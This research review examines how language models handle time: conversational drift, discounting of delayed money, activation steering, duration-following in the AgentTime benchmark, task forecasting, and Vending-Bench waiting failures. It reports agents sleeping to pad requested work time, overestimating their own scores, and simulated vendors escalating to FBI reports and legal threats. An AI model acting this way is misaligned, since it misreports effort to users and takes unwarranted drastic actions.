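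Later experiments fit this explanation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics. Over 20 turns, each model drifted towards its own characteristic way of talking, largely regardless of the topic. The same happened when they replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most pairs of models talked coherently for a while, then began repeating each other's last message and kept doing so until the experiment stopped. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) traces repetition within a single model to particular internal features, mainly in the middle and final layers of the three fairly small models tested.

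Drift of this kind is not evidence for or against boredom. A bored speaker changes the subject, but so does one who exaggerates a little with every reply. The loops are ambiguous too, because the program required another message each time. Two people who had said goodbye and were then forced to keep talking would also repeat themselves.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports another 200 conversations for each of several newer models. The bliss state occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of two of the 4.6 models usually ended in exchanges of single emoji. More than half the conversations between copies of Mythos Preview stayed coherent but kept returning to their inability to end. Some pairs began by inventing a small project, which they dropped within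 a few turns. A change of training seems to have altered how the conversations lose direction without giving the models a lasting purpose.

Models can keep a project going if the program around them helps. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a permanent memory and ten rounds with no task. All the runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects that lasted several rounds. One o3 agent started with ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings for each other, wrote a program to test it and then looked for its own mistakes. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized about its own nature. Szeider's instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which may explain some of the persistence. His program also included a simple artificial boredom signal, which compared the agent's latest reflections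 with earlier ones and warned it when they were more than 70% similar, although ten rounds were rarely enough to trigger the warning.

Two other results come closer to boredom in the models themselves. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then perform the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. When the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Training doesn't obviously explain this, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But the models chose before they started, so their choices show a dislike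 of certain kinds of task rather than boredom in the usual sense, which builds up during a task.

Anthropic also observed a build-up when a user sent Mythos Preview nothing but "hi", again and again. For about seven turns, the model's replies tried to make sense of the pattern. Then it started a diversion, often a serial story with a large cast of animals, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. It frequently tried to get the user to write anything else, and eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". A boredom signal would produce a change of behaviour after enough repetition, but so would having learned from human text how a witty person responds to a tiresome one, and this test can't distinguish the two. A better test would give the model a dull job, an interesting alternative and a free choice of when to switch, and vary how much of the dull job it had already done.

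Any boredom signal in a language model would depend on the tokens it processes, not on elapsed time. A user who sends "hi" once a day for 100 days gives the model the same text as one who sends it 100 times in two minutes, unless the harness adds the dates. A brain-like AGI at k = 1,000 would spend about 270 subjective years with the first user and about a day and a half with the second.

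## Language models asked to choose between money now and money later

A single question can test a model's patience, whereas testing for boredom takes many turns. Economists have long asked people whether they would rather have a small sum now or a larger one later, and researchers now ask language models the same questions. The models receive no money and don't wait, so these experiments show how a model treats a delay described in a prompt, which may differ from how it would act during a real one.

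### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each extra day of delay, while a hyperbolic discounter reduces it by a percentage that shrinks as the delay grows. Economists can tell the two apart by asking people whether they would rather have $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and whether they would rather have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the 30-day question in a set of tests for language models.

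Suppose an exponential discounter divides an amount by 1.2 for each day of delay, and a hyperbolic discounter divides it by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in days. This is what each option is worth to them today:

| | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $100 | $91.67 | $0.42 | $0.39 |
| Hyperbolic | $100 | $91.67 | $14.29 | $15.28 |

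The exponential and hyperbolic discounters both take the $100 now. With a month's notice, the exponential discounter still prefers the earlier payment, but the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait the extra day. When day 30 arrives, the hyperbolic discounter switches and takes the $100. Many people answer the two questions as the hyperbolic discounter does. An agent that did the same might agree to wait for something and then back out when the time came.

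### Hyperbolic curves in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which a model would choose either option equally often. For example, a model that chose equally often between $1,000 now and $2,000 in 12 months would value money due in a year at half its face value. They then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fit these values better.

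The hyperbolic curve fitted the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Larger models' answers generally fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. This trend covers only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the comparison left out the rest.

How patient a model is depends on its discount rate as well as the shape of its discount curve. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve falls slowly at long delays. But a hyperbolic discounter who halves the value of money due in one month values money due in 60 months at less than 2% of its face value, while an exponential discounter who takes off 1% a month values the same money at 55%.

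### Interest rates for a user's money

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) directly measured how patient models are. They told each model that it was "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best matched the model's choices.

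The 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, had rates between 3.8% and 11.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate. The later Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a rate of 6.8% and switched more cleanly from the early payment to the late one as the late payment grew. Changing the user's name made almost no difference in the six models that Fish and colleagues tested for this.

Another test measured whether models could follow someone else's discount rate. The prompt gave an interest rate, from 1% to 20%, that the user wanted the decisions to follow, and the later payments were close to the amount at which the right answer changes. All 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 99%. So the rates in the main experiment are defaults, which a model can replace when a user states a different one.

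An exponential discounter has the same yearly rate at every delay, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate falls as the delay gets longer. The results for six of the models show both patterns:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
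| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o's discount rate falls by half after the first month, which roughly matches the hyperbolic curve in *Utility Engineering*. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus are nearly constant, so these models discount almost exponentially. The trend towards hyperbolic discounting in more capable models doesn't seem to have continued, although Gemini 3 Pro is an exception and the two studies worded their questions differently.

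A high discount rate for the first month may not reflect impatience. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro turned down $105 in a month, partly because $5 wouldn't compensate the user for keeping track of the payment. Suppose a model discounts at 5% a year but also adds $1 for the inconvenience of any delay. To give up $100 now, it would require about $101.42 after a month or $129.40 after five years, which imply annual rates of about 17% and 5.2%. A fixed cost of waiting can therefore make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic.

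### Answers without an orderly pattern

Some models don't have a sensible discount curve of either shape. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer delays, like a saver who asks for 5% interest in total over one year but only 2% in total over ten. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as people do, though it hardly discounted over short ones.

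A related test examined whether models notice when a delay makes a reward useless. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline for the money to arrive. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A version of Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, got at least 95% right. Some of the smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

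A discount rate fitted to a weaker model's choices may describe little more than a tendency to pick the first option. The newer commercial models are more consistent, so any argument about what patience in language models means has to rest mainly on them.

### How far prompts move a model

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and each model had to name the first choice at which it would rather wait. The study repeated this after telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to act as an AI, a human, a finance minister or someone living through a disaster.

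Each answer was converted into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible gap between the future-oriented and present-oriented prompts was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before they answer, came close to that gap. GPT-4o discounted later money more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

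DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also gave more patient answers in the role of finance minister and less patient answers in a disaster scenario. No model changed its answers much when told that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe.

The "AI" prompt is the most relevant to thinking speed. When told to act as an AI, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini made much the same choices as when told to be future-oriented. If they had been simulating a fast thinker with human patience scaled to its speed, they should have become less willing to wait. But the prompt didn't mention speed, and the word "AI" may just have led them to calculate carefully.

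### Changing the preference inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's time preference by altering its internal activity, the long lists of numbers passed from layer to layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers responsible for this preference in their version of Qwen3-4B. One of their methods, activation patching, copies part of the activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another to see whether the answer changes. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network.

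In these layers, the activity for different time horizons is ordered from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this activity turns into a preference for one of the two options. The same layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so they aren't used only for patience.

The researchers changed the preference with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity as it runs. They built the pattern from the difference between the model's activity on long-term and short-term answers. At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse. They call this evidence suggestive.

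Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got larger effects in Qwen3-32B. They built their pattern from pairs of phrases about planning, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and where it wants to be in ten years. Then they gave the model prompts in which a user with an offer asks whether to take a sum now or a larger one between an hour and ten years later.

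Averaged over all the delays, the unsteered model chose to wait once the later sum was 2.67 times the immediate one. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. For a ten-year delay, the two steered ratios differed by a factor of more than 56. That is probably an underestimate, because the model steered towards the short term turned down even the largest offer, 100 times the immediate sum. Steering with random patterns of the same strength had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

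The phrases about planning didn't involve personal money, yet the pattern they produced changed the model's choices about money. The model seems to use some of the same internal processes to discuss a ten-year strategy and to judge a ten-year wait. If so, it has learned a concept of calendar time from human writing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because long-term phrases also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and Mráz and Shenk warn that their pattern may include those differences too.

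### Whose years are they?

All these delays are in human units, and the models treat them much as people do. The simplest explanation is that models imitate the human writing they learn from, which includes descriptions of impatient people as well as textbooks on compound interest. On this view, a model's patience depends on calendar time only because the patience of the people it learned from does.

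Some models explain their choices as imitations of what people would choose. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek how it had arrived at its answer, the reply referred to research on hyperbolic discounting and added, "I simulated what a likely human response would be." Qwen3 gave a similar account. These accounts are weak evidence of imitation, because a model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it produced the answer. DeepSeek also gave two different answers to the same list and defended both as typical of people.

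The models don't closely match people, though. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard questionnaire on which people typically value money about 77 days away at half its face value. The models they tested discounted three to eight times less steeply. GPT-5 discounted at about 5% a year, a rate at which money would have to be some 14 years away to lose half its value. If these models imitate anyone, they probably imitate people who write about money more than people who are waiting for it.

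A rival explanation is that the models are answering on behalf of a user. *EconEvals* told them to do so, and Mráz and Shenk wrote their questions as requests for advice. The user lives in calendar time and could earn interest on the money while waiting, so a discount rate of about 5% a year is sensible. The model's own speed is irrelevant, just as a financial adviser's quick thinking is no reason for a client to cash in a pension early. If so, anchored patience is the correct answer and doesn't show that the model failed to adjust its values.

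This fits *EconEvals* well, especially how easily models adopt a rate the user states. It fits less well where researchers asked what the model itself would prefer, as Mazyaki and colleagues did. Gemini switched to the later payment only when waiting three more weeks would get it 20 cents instead of 15. That implies a return of roughly 15,000% a year, compared with 5 to 11% for the Gemini models in *EconEvals*. Some of the difference must come from the small amounts, since a few cents are hardly worth waiting for, so it can't all come from whose money it was. Still, the difference shows that a single discount rate can't describe a model well.

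The two explanations are compatible, since models also learn how to give advice from human writing. The results are evidence against a third explanation, that models have their own level of patience, which depends on how fast they run. Current models produce words about 26 times as fast as people speak. A person with a discount rate of 5% a year, sped up that much and running all the time, would want about $356 in a year instead of $100 now. No model in *EconEvals* came close to that.

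But a model does no thinking while it is suspended. *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) measures how long a period seems to an agent by how much the agent's memory changes, and derives both exponential and hyperbolic discounting from the agent's model of the world. By this measure, if nothing in a suspended model's memory changes, the wait has no length for it, and it would need no extra money to wait, except to cover the risk of never being paid. If a model's patience followed its own clock, its discount rates should therefore be either very high or near zero. The observed rates are close to the returns that human savers and investors expect.

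### A test with a faster model

None of these experiments changed how fast the model ran or told it that it thinks faster than people, and no published study of discounting seems to have done either. Faster hardware alone wouldn't test the effect of speed, because a model that gets the same text and has no clock can't detect the difference. Experimenters would have to tell the model its speed or put times into the text.

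Some of the necessary methods already exist. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares how models play games that pause while they think with how they play the same games at normal, 1.5 times and double speed, but it measures scores rather than patience. Models' time estimates also partly reflect their speed. In *AgentTime* (2026), two models' estimates of how long a skilled human would need for a task were three to four times their estimates for themselves.

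A first experiment could add a new introduction to the usual questions, telling some models that they think at human speed and others that they think 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) and will keep running during the delay. Each model would then choose between $100 now and a larger sum in 8.8 hours, which is a subjective year at the faster speed. At an annual discount rate of 5%, a fast model would require half a cent extra if it discounts by clock time (anchored patience) and $5 extra if it discounts by subjective time (rescaled patience). The experimenters should ask separately about the model's own reward and a user's money, because only the first should depend on the model's speed. They should also include models told that they will be suspended until the payment arrives.

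A model might just imitate the impatient fast minds that are common in fiction, so a stronger test would use real waiting. An agent with access to a clock could choose between a rough result now and a better one later, and continue with other work while it waits. Suppose it accepts waits of up to ten minutes when it writes 50 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, its patience is anchored if the limit is still ten minutes and rescaled if the limit falls to 40 seconds. The result should be something the agent can't produce, such as a laboratory measurement, because otherwise a faster agent would have a good reason to do the work itself instead of waiting.

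## Language models asked to work for a set length of time

An agent can keep to a ten-minute limit, whichever clock measures it, only if it can tell roughly when ten minutes have passed. Users already rely on this ability when they tell a coding agent to spend an hour on a task.

When a user asks a model to work for an hour, the meaning of "an hour" depends on the user's purpose. A user who wants results after an hour-long meeting means clock time, but one who wants an hour's worth of care means an amount of work, which clock time measures poorly when speeds differ. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 180,000 tokens in an hour, while one that writes 750 per second can produce 2.7 million.

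### Requests from one minute to 60 hours

*AgentTime*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how well agents follow requests to work for a set length of time. Its 222 tasks come from 18 older benchmarks and include science questions, programming, office work and AI research. The researchers ended each task with the instruction "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a duration. Each agent attempted each task three times with different durations, each usually about four times as long as the one before (for example, 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes). Durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours across the benchmark.

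The agents could check the time at any point. They got no signal to stop, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest time requested for that task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran in the company's own harness, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
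|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2× | 12.1× |

A typical error of 2× would mean running for twice or half the requested time. The last column comes from comparing runs of the same task, using the formula

running time ∝ (requested time)^b

If b is 1, the agent's working time is proportional to the time requested, and if b is 0, the requested time has no effect. Fable's b was 0.24, Sol's 0.58 and Astra's 0.90. With a request 16 times longer, Fable would work about 1.9 times as long (16^0.24) and Astra about 12.1 times as long (16^0.90).

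Astra's working time was therefore close to anchored, while Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected Fable much more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve (b = 0.77). On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

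The 5% margin is strict for short requests, since an agent asked to work for 75 seconds has to stop between about 71 and 79 seconds. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on a task's shortest request.

### Swapping the harnesses

Fable's harness could have caused the difference, so the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 questions and 16 longer jobs. For a request 16 times longer, the fitted values of b imply these increases in running time:

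| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.7× | 12.8× |

The model clearly matters more than the harness, but the harness had some effect. Astra finished on time in 61% of these runs in Codex and only 27% in Claude Code. Part of that drop may come from the outside service that connected Astra to Claude Code, where a typical step took 25 seconds. Steps that long make it hard to match a requested time of 75 seconds accurately.

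Fable's transcripts suggest one reason for its poor timing. It did most of its thinking before it first looked at the clock, and then counted the requested time from that moment. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

The experiments don't show why Astra does better. The researchers suspect that developers can teach models to follow instructions about duration by rewarding them for it in training.

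### Working, re-checking and sleeping

An agent can finish on time without spending all of that time on useful work. The researchers classified 158 of Astra's runs from the transcripts. In 74 of them, Astra re-checked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In 14, it appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command, which makes the computer wait for a set period.

Astra slept in only 14 of its 158 jobs (9%), but all 14 were among the 49 longer jobs it finished on time, so it slept in 29% of those. It was still changing the result or running a necessary program near the end in only 11 of the 49. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. Fable was still working near the end of all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few to tell us much.

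An agent that sleeps until the hour is up meets the time requirement but not the purpose of the request. This does little harm if the user is in a meeting, but a user waiting at the screen would rather have had the answer sooner, and a user who wanted an hour of careful work didn't get it. In these runs, the agent's working time is anchored to the clock but distorted by the time it spends sleeping.

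The instruction encourages some of this, because it requires the full period even for a question that needs much less. Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, found an answer in roughly 20, and spent the rest checking the clock. Most users would probably prefer an agent that stopped and said it had finished, but *AgentTime* would count stopping then as early.

### Why more time rarely helped

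The longest time agents were asked to spend on a task was usually 16 times the shortest, but their scores at the two durations were the same on nearly two thirds of tasks. Scores were higher at the longer duration on about a quarter of tasks and lower on the rest. Extra time shouldn't make an answer worse, and each agent did each task only once per duration, so the drops are probably mostly due to chance, as are some of the gains.

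Many tasks were too easy or too hard for the models to improve much with more time. Astra correctly answered an average of 96% of the questions on one science benchmark across the three durations, and Fable failed every run on a benchmark about reproducing research results. Fable barely used the additional time, while Astra spent part of it re-checking its work or idle.

Agents may also stop improving their work while they still have time left because they think it is already good. In a preliminary study, the researchers had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points, and Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s for work that passed fewer than half the tests.

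Extra time helps when an agent would otherwise stop too soon. On one office task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

### Forecasting how long a task will take

The researchers also asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, then timed the agent on that task in a separate session with no requested duration. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too long. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

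So Astra can keep to a set length of time without knowing how long a task will take. It only has to check the clock and decide whether to continue. To forecast how long the task will take, it has to predict how much work it will do and how fast.

Earlier models hardly adjusted their forecasts to the task. When asked to rebuild programs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted that most would take about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes.

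Forecasts were further off on shorter tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or fixing a bug, that mostly took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's forecasts averaged 7.0 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, more often guessed too low, and their forecasts had no clear relation to the real times.

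GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Its median forecast was 7.8 times too long at the lowest setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest. The error shrank without any improvement in forecasting, because the model took longer and the real duration moved closer to the minutes it would have guessed anyway.

Garikaparthi also tested whether models could at least tell which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. Guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, but if all four models tested were guessing, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in eight. Some pairs also differed by less than a second. The test is therefore weaker evidence than the forecasts.

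### Remembering how long a task took

Estimating how long a task took should be easier than forecasting it, because a finished run leaves a record. *AgentTime* tested how well the three agents could estimate the time they had spent on 23 finished tasks, removing information in stages. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents were almost exactly right. Removing their tools made little difference as long as they could still read the session record, which is full of file dates, log entries and reports such as "Finished in 2.34s".

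The estimates got much worse when the researchers removed these clues. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. On the remaining tasks, the typical error without timestamps was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

Agents can also estimate a duration from how much they have done. In a preliminary study of Claude Code, the number of events in the transcript correlated with running time at 0.91, slightly more strongly than the agents' own estimates did (0.86). But an earlier post by the same researchers, *Your agents are not time aware*, reports that the estimates still helped predict running time after controlling for the transcript's length. So agents seem to use more than a count of tokens, though probably not an internal clock.

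Counting events doesn't help an agent time a wait in which nothing happens. According to the post, agents in the AI Village, a project in which several agents share a computer environment, tracked time very accurately when they could see timestamps. Across 6,070 pauses in which they chose to stay idle, their errors more than doubled. They also copied each other's estimates. One agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when the true figure was 74, a second confirmed it within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

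Without such a record, Garikaparthi got even worse answers. GPT-4o's estimate was about 30 seconds for some multi-step jobs that ran for ten minutes.

### Human estimates and a missing clock

Researchers propose two causes for these errors. The first is that models learn about durations from people. Their training data includes project plans, textbooks and blog posts that record how long software took to build, and until recently people wrote all of it. A model that has learned that a feature takes two weeks may give the same estimate for its own work.

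This can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 and Sol made some allowance for their own speed. As mentioned earlier, they gave a skilled human three to four times as long as themselves. The two estimates were almost the same for short tasks, but for long ones the human estimate was about ten times as large. For rebuilding a large program called LuaJIT, Fable 5 estimated 240,000 minutes for a human and 480 for itself. Its estimate for itself may also have a human origin, since 480 minutes is exactly one eight-hour working day.

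The second cause is that a language model has no internal clock. It can't convert its token count into seconds without a measure of its speed, which depends on the hardware, the network and how many other users the company is serving. It is also poor at predicting how many tokens it will produce. When Garikaparthi switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, the model produced three to five times as many tokens, but its predictions didn't rise to match.

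The learned human estimates better explain why forecasts are usually too long, and the missing clock explains why recall fails without timestamps. The two problems need different remedies, because a clock fixes recall almost completely, but Astra's forecasts were still wrong by a factor of nearly three even though it had access to one.

A correction factor might improve forecasts. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove the average error, though individual forecasts would still be off. Models don't reliably apply such corrections themselves. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far it had overestimated one task, but its estimates for some of the next tasks were still off by a factor of two to four. A fixed correction would also go out of date whenever the company ran the model on faster hardware. None of these experiments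 deliberately varied the hardware's speed, so they don't show whether a faster model would adjust.

### Weeks quoted for minutes of work

A coding agent planning a new feature might estimate three or four days for the database, a week for the server and one or two weeks for the user interface, then finish everything in eleven minutes. The wrong estimate is harmless if the user finds it funny and tells the agent to go ahead, but it matters more when the agent acts on it.

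To decide whether to continue, an agent has to compare the remaining work with the remaining time. If it finishes the first phase in four minutes but expects the second to take two weeks, it may stop, make a quick patch instead of a proper repair, or interrupt the user to ask whether to go on. Small jobs don't cause this problem because the agent expects them to take only a few hours. The agent therefore tends to abandon large jobs, where its speed would have saved the most time.

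Dividing work into phases may be a human habit. People stop between phases partly because they get tired or the week ends, and neither reason applies to a language model. Phases can still be useful to the person who checks the work, but then their length should depend on how much that person can review at once.

Agents can also underestimate how long a task will take when the slow part is another program. Suppose a server takes two minutes to start. An agent that checks its log after 30 seconds may see no activity, conclude that the server has hung, and restart it, which starts the two minutes over. A two-minute start and a two-hour database scan may look the same to the agent, because each is one tool call followed by one result.

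The harness can prevent much of this by adding the elapsed time and the duration of the last command to every turn. It can also wake the agent when a slow program finishes, so the agent doesn't have to keep checking. For forecasts, Garikaparthi recommends keeping a log of how long similar tasks took. Unlike a fixed correction, a log stays accurate as models get faster, as long as old entries are removed. He also advises setting time limits in the surrounding system instead of relying on the model to stop itself.

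Astra's results suggest that this last piece of advice is already less necessary for some models, at least when they can check a clock. A deadline is harder to keep when the model can't see the time or depends on someone else's replies, as in negotiations.

### Waiting for a delivery

The most dramatic misjudged waits come from a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500 to run a vending machine business and charged it $2 a day. The model ordered stock by email and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. A second AI agent, standing in for a human worker, filled the machine. Simulated time advanced only when the model acted, by five minutes to five hours per action, or when it chose to wait until the next day.

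On the delivery date, models often assumed that the goods had already arrived. But some deliveries came later in the day, so a model that tried to restock in the morning got an error. Many models treated this error as a crisis, when they could have waited for the delivery email or checked the stock again that afternoon.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up and wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, although it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It first gave the supplier 30 days' notice of legal action, then gradually shortened the notice to one second in later emails.

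No supplier can arrange a refund in a second, so Haiku's notice period was distorted. Nothing suggests that Haiku had rescaled it to its own speed, which stayed about the same while the notice period shrank by a factor of 2.6 million. Haiku just made a stronger threat in each email, which resembles the drift in conversations between copies of Claude.

These failures weren't universal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a breakdown after noticing the date on a delivery email. A full context doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns, because most models kept selling for some time after theirs had filled up. Waiting could also become an error. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more and seemed to get stuck waiting for one day after another.

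Later versions are harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation now lasts a full year, some deliveries arrive late or never, and a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a competitive version, at $11,182. The competition makes that figure hard to compare with the human estimate, but running a business for a year is a large improvement on closing it after 18 days.

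*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer models 20 machines each for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple set of restocking rules. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with products the warehouse didn't have, while an order was still on its way. The system rejected all 49 requests. Kimi then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the models of 2025 had failed to do.

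This is encouraging, but *AutoVend* also makes waiting easier, because deliveries always take three days and a daily report lists the goods in transit. Some models still acted too soon. One day after visiting a machine, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit it again and added four items. The machine had earned about 5 yuan between the two visits.

Microsoft describes the same difficulty in tasks where an agent has to watch for something, such as concert tickets going on sale. Agents either reload the page constantly or give up after a few attempts. An agent that reloads the page every two seconds makes ten attempts in 20 seconds, but the tickets may not go on sale for days.

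## Language models negotiating against a deadline

An agent working alone can meet a deadline by stopping, but a negotiator also needs the other side to agree, so it has to judge when a mediocre offer is better than the risk of no deal. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether language models can make this judgment. They had pairs of models bargain over a job offer with four to six minutes to reach a deal.

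### Four minutes to agree on a job

One model played a hiring manager and the other a candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, holiday and start date. Each had a secret table showing how many points every option was worth to it. Some trades helped both sides. Ten days' holiday, for example, gave the candidate 4,000 points and took only 1,200 from the manager. Either side could walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

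On each turn, a model either sent a message and a proposed contract or accepted the other side's last proposal. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Because models write much faster than people talk, the program also deducted speaking time for each message, at 150 words a minute. A 90-word message used 36 seconds, and a pair with 240 seconds could exchange at most 600 words. The program deducted no speaking time for the structured proposal or any private reasoning, but the real time spent generating them still counted. The instructions explained the speaking rule to both models.

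In the control condition, the researchers stated the time limit once, at the start. In the other condition, each message from the opponent arrived with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left". Pairs of the chat version of GPT-5.1 closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) in the control condition and 97 of 300 (32%) with the countdown. The countdown raised the rate from 0% to 8% with a 240-second limit, and from 11% to 56% with a 360-second limit.

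The countdown made the models more willing to accept offers, though it didn't improve the offers themselves. For offers of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown.

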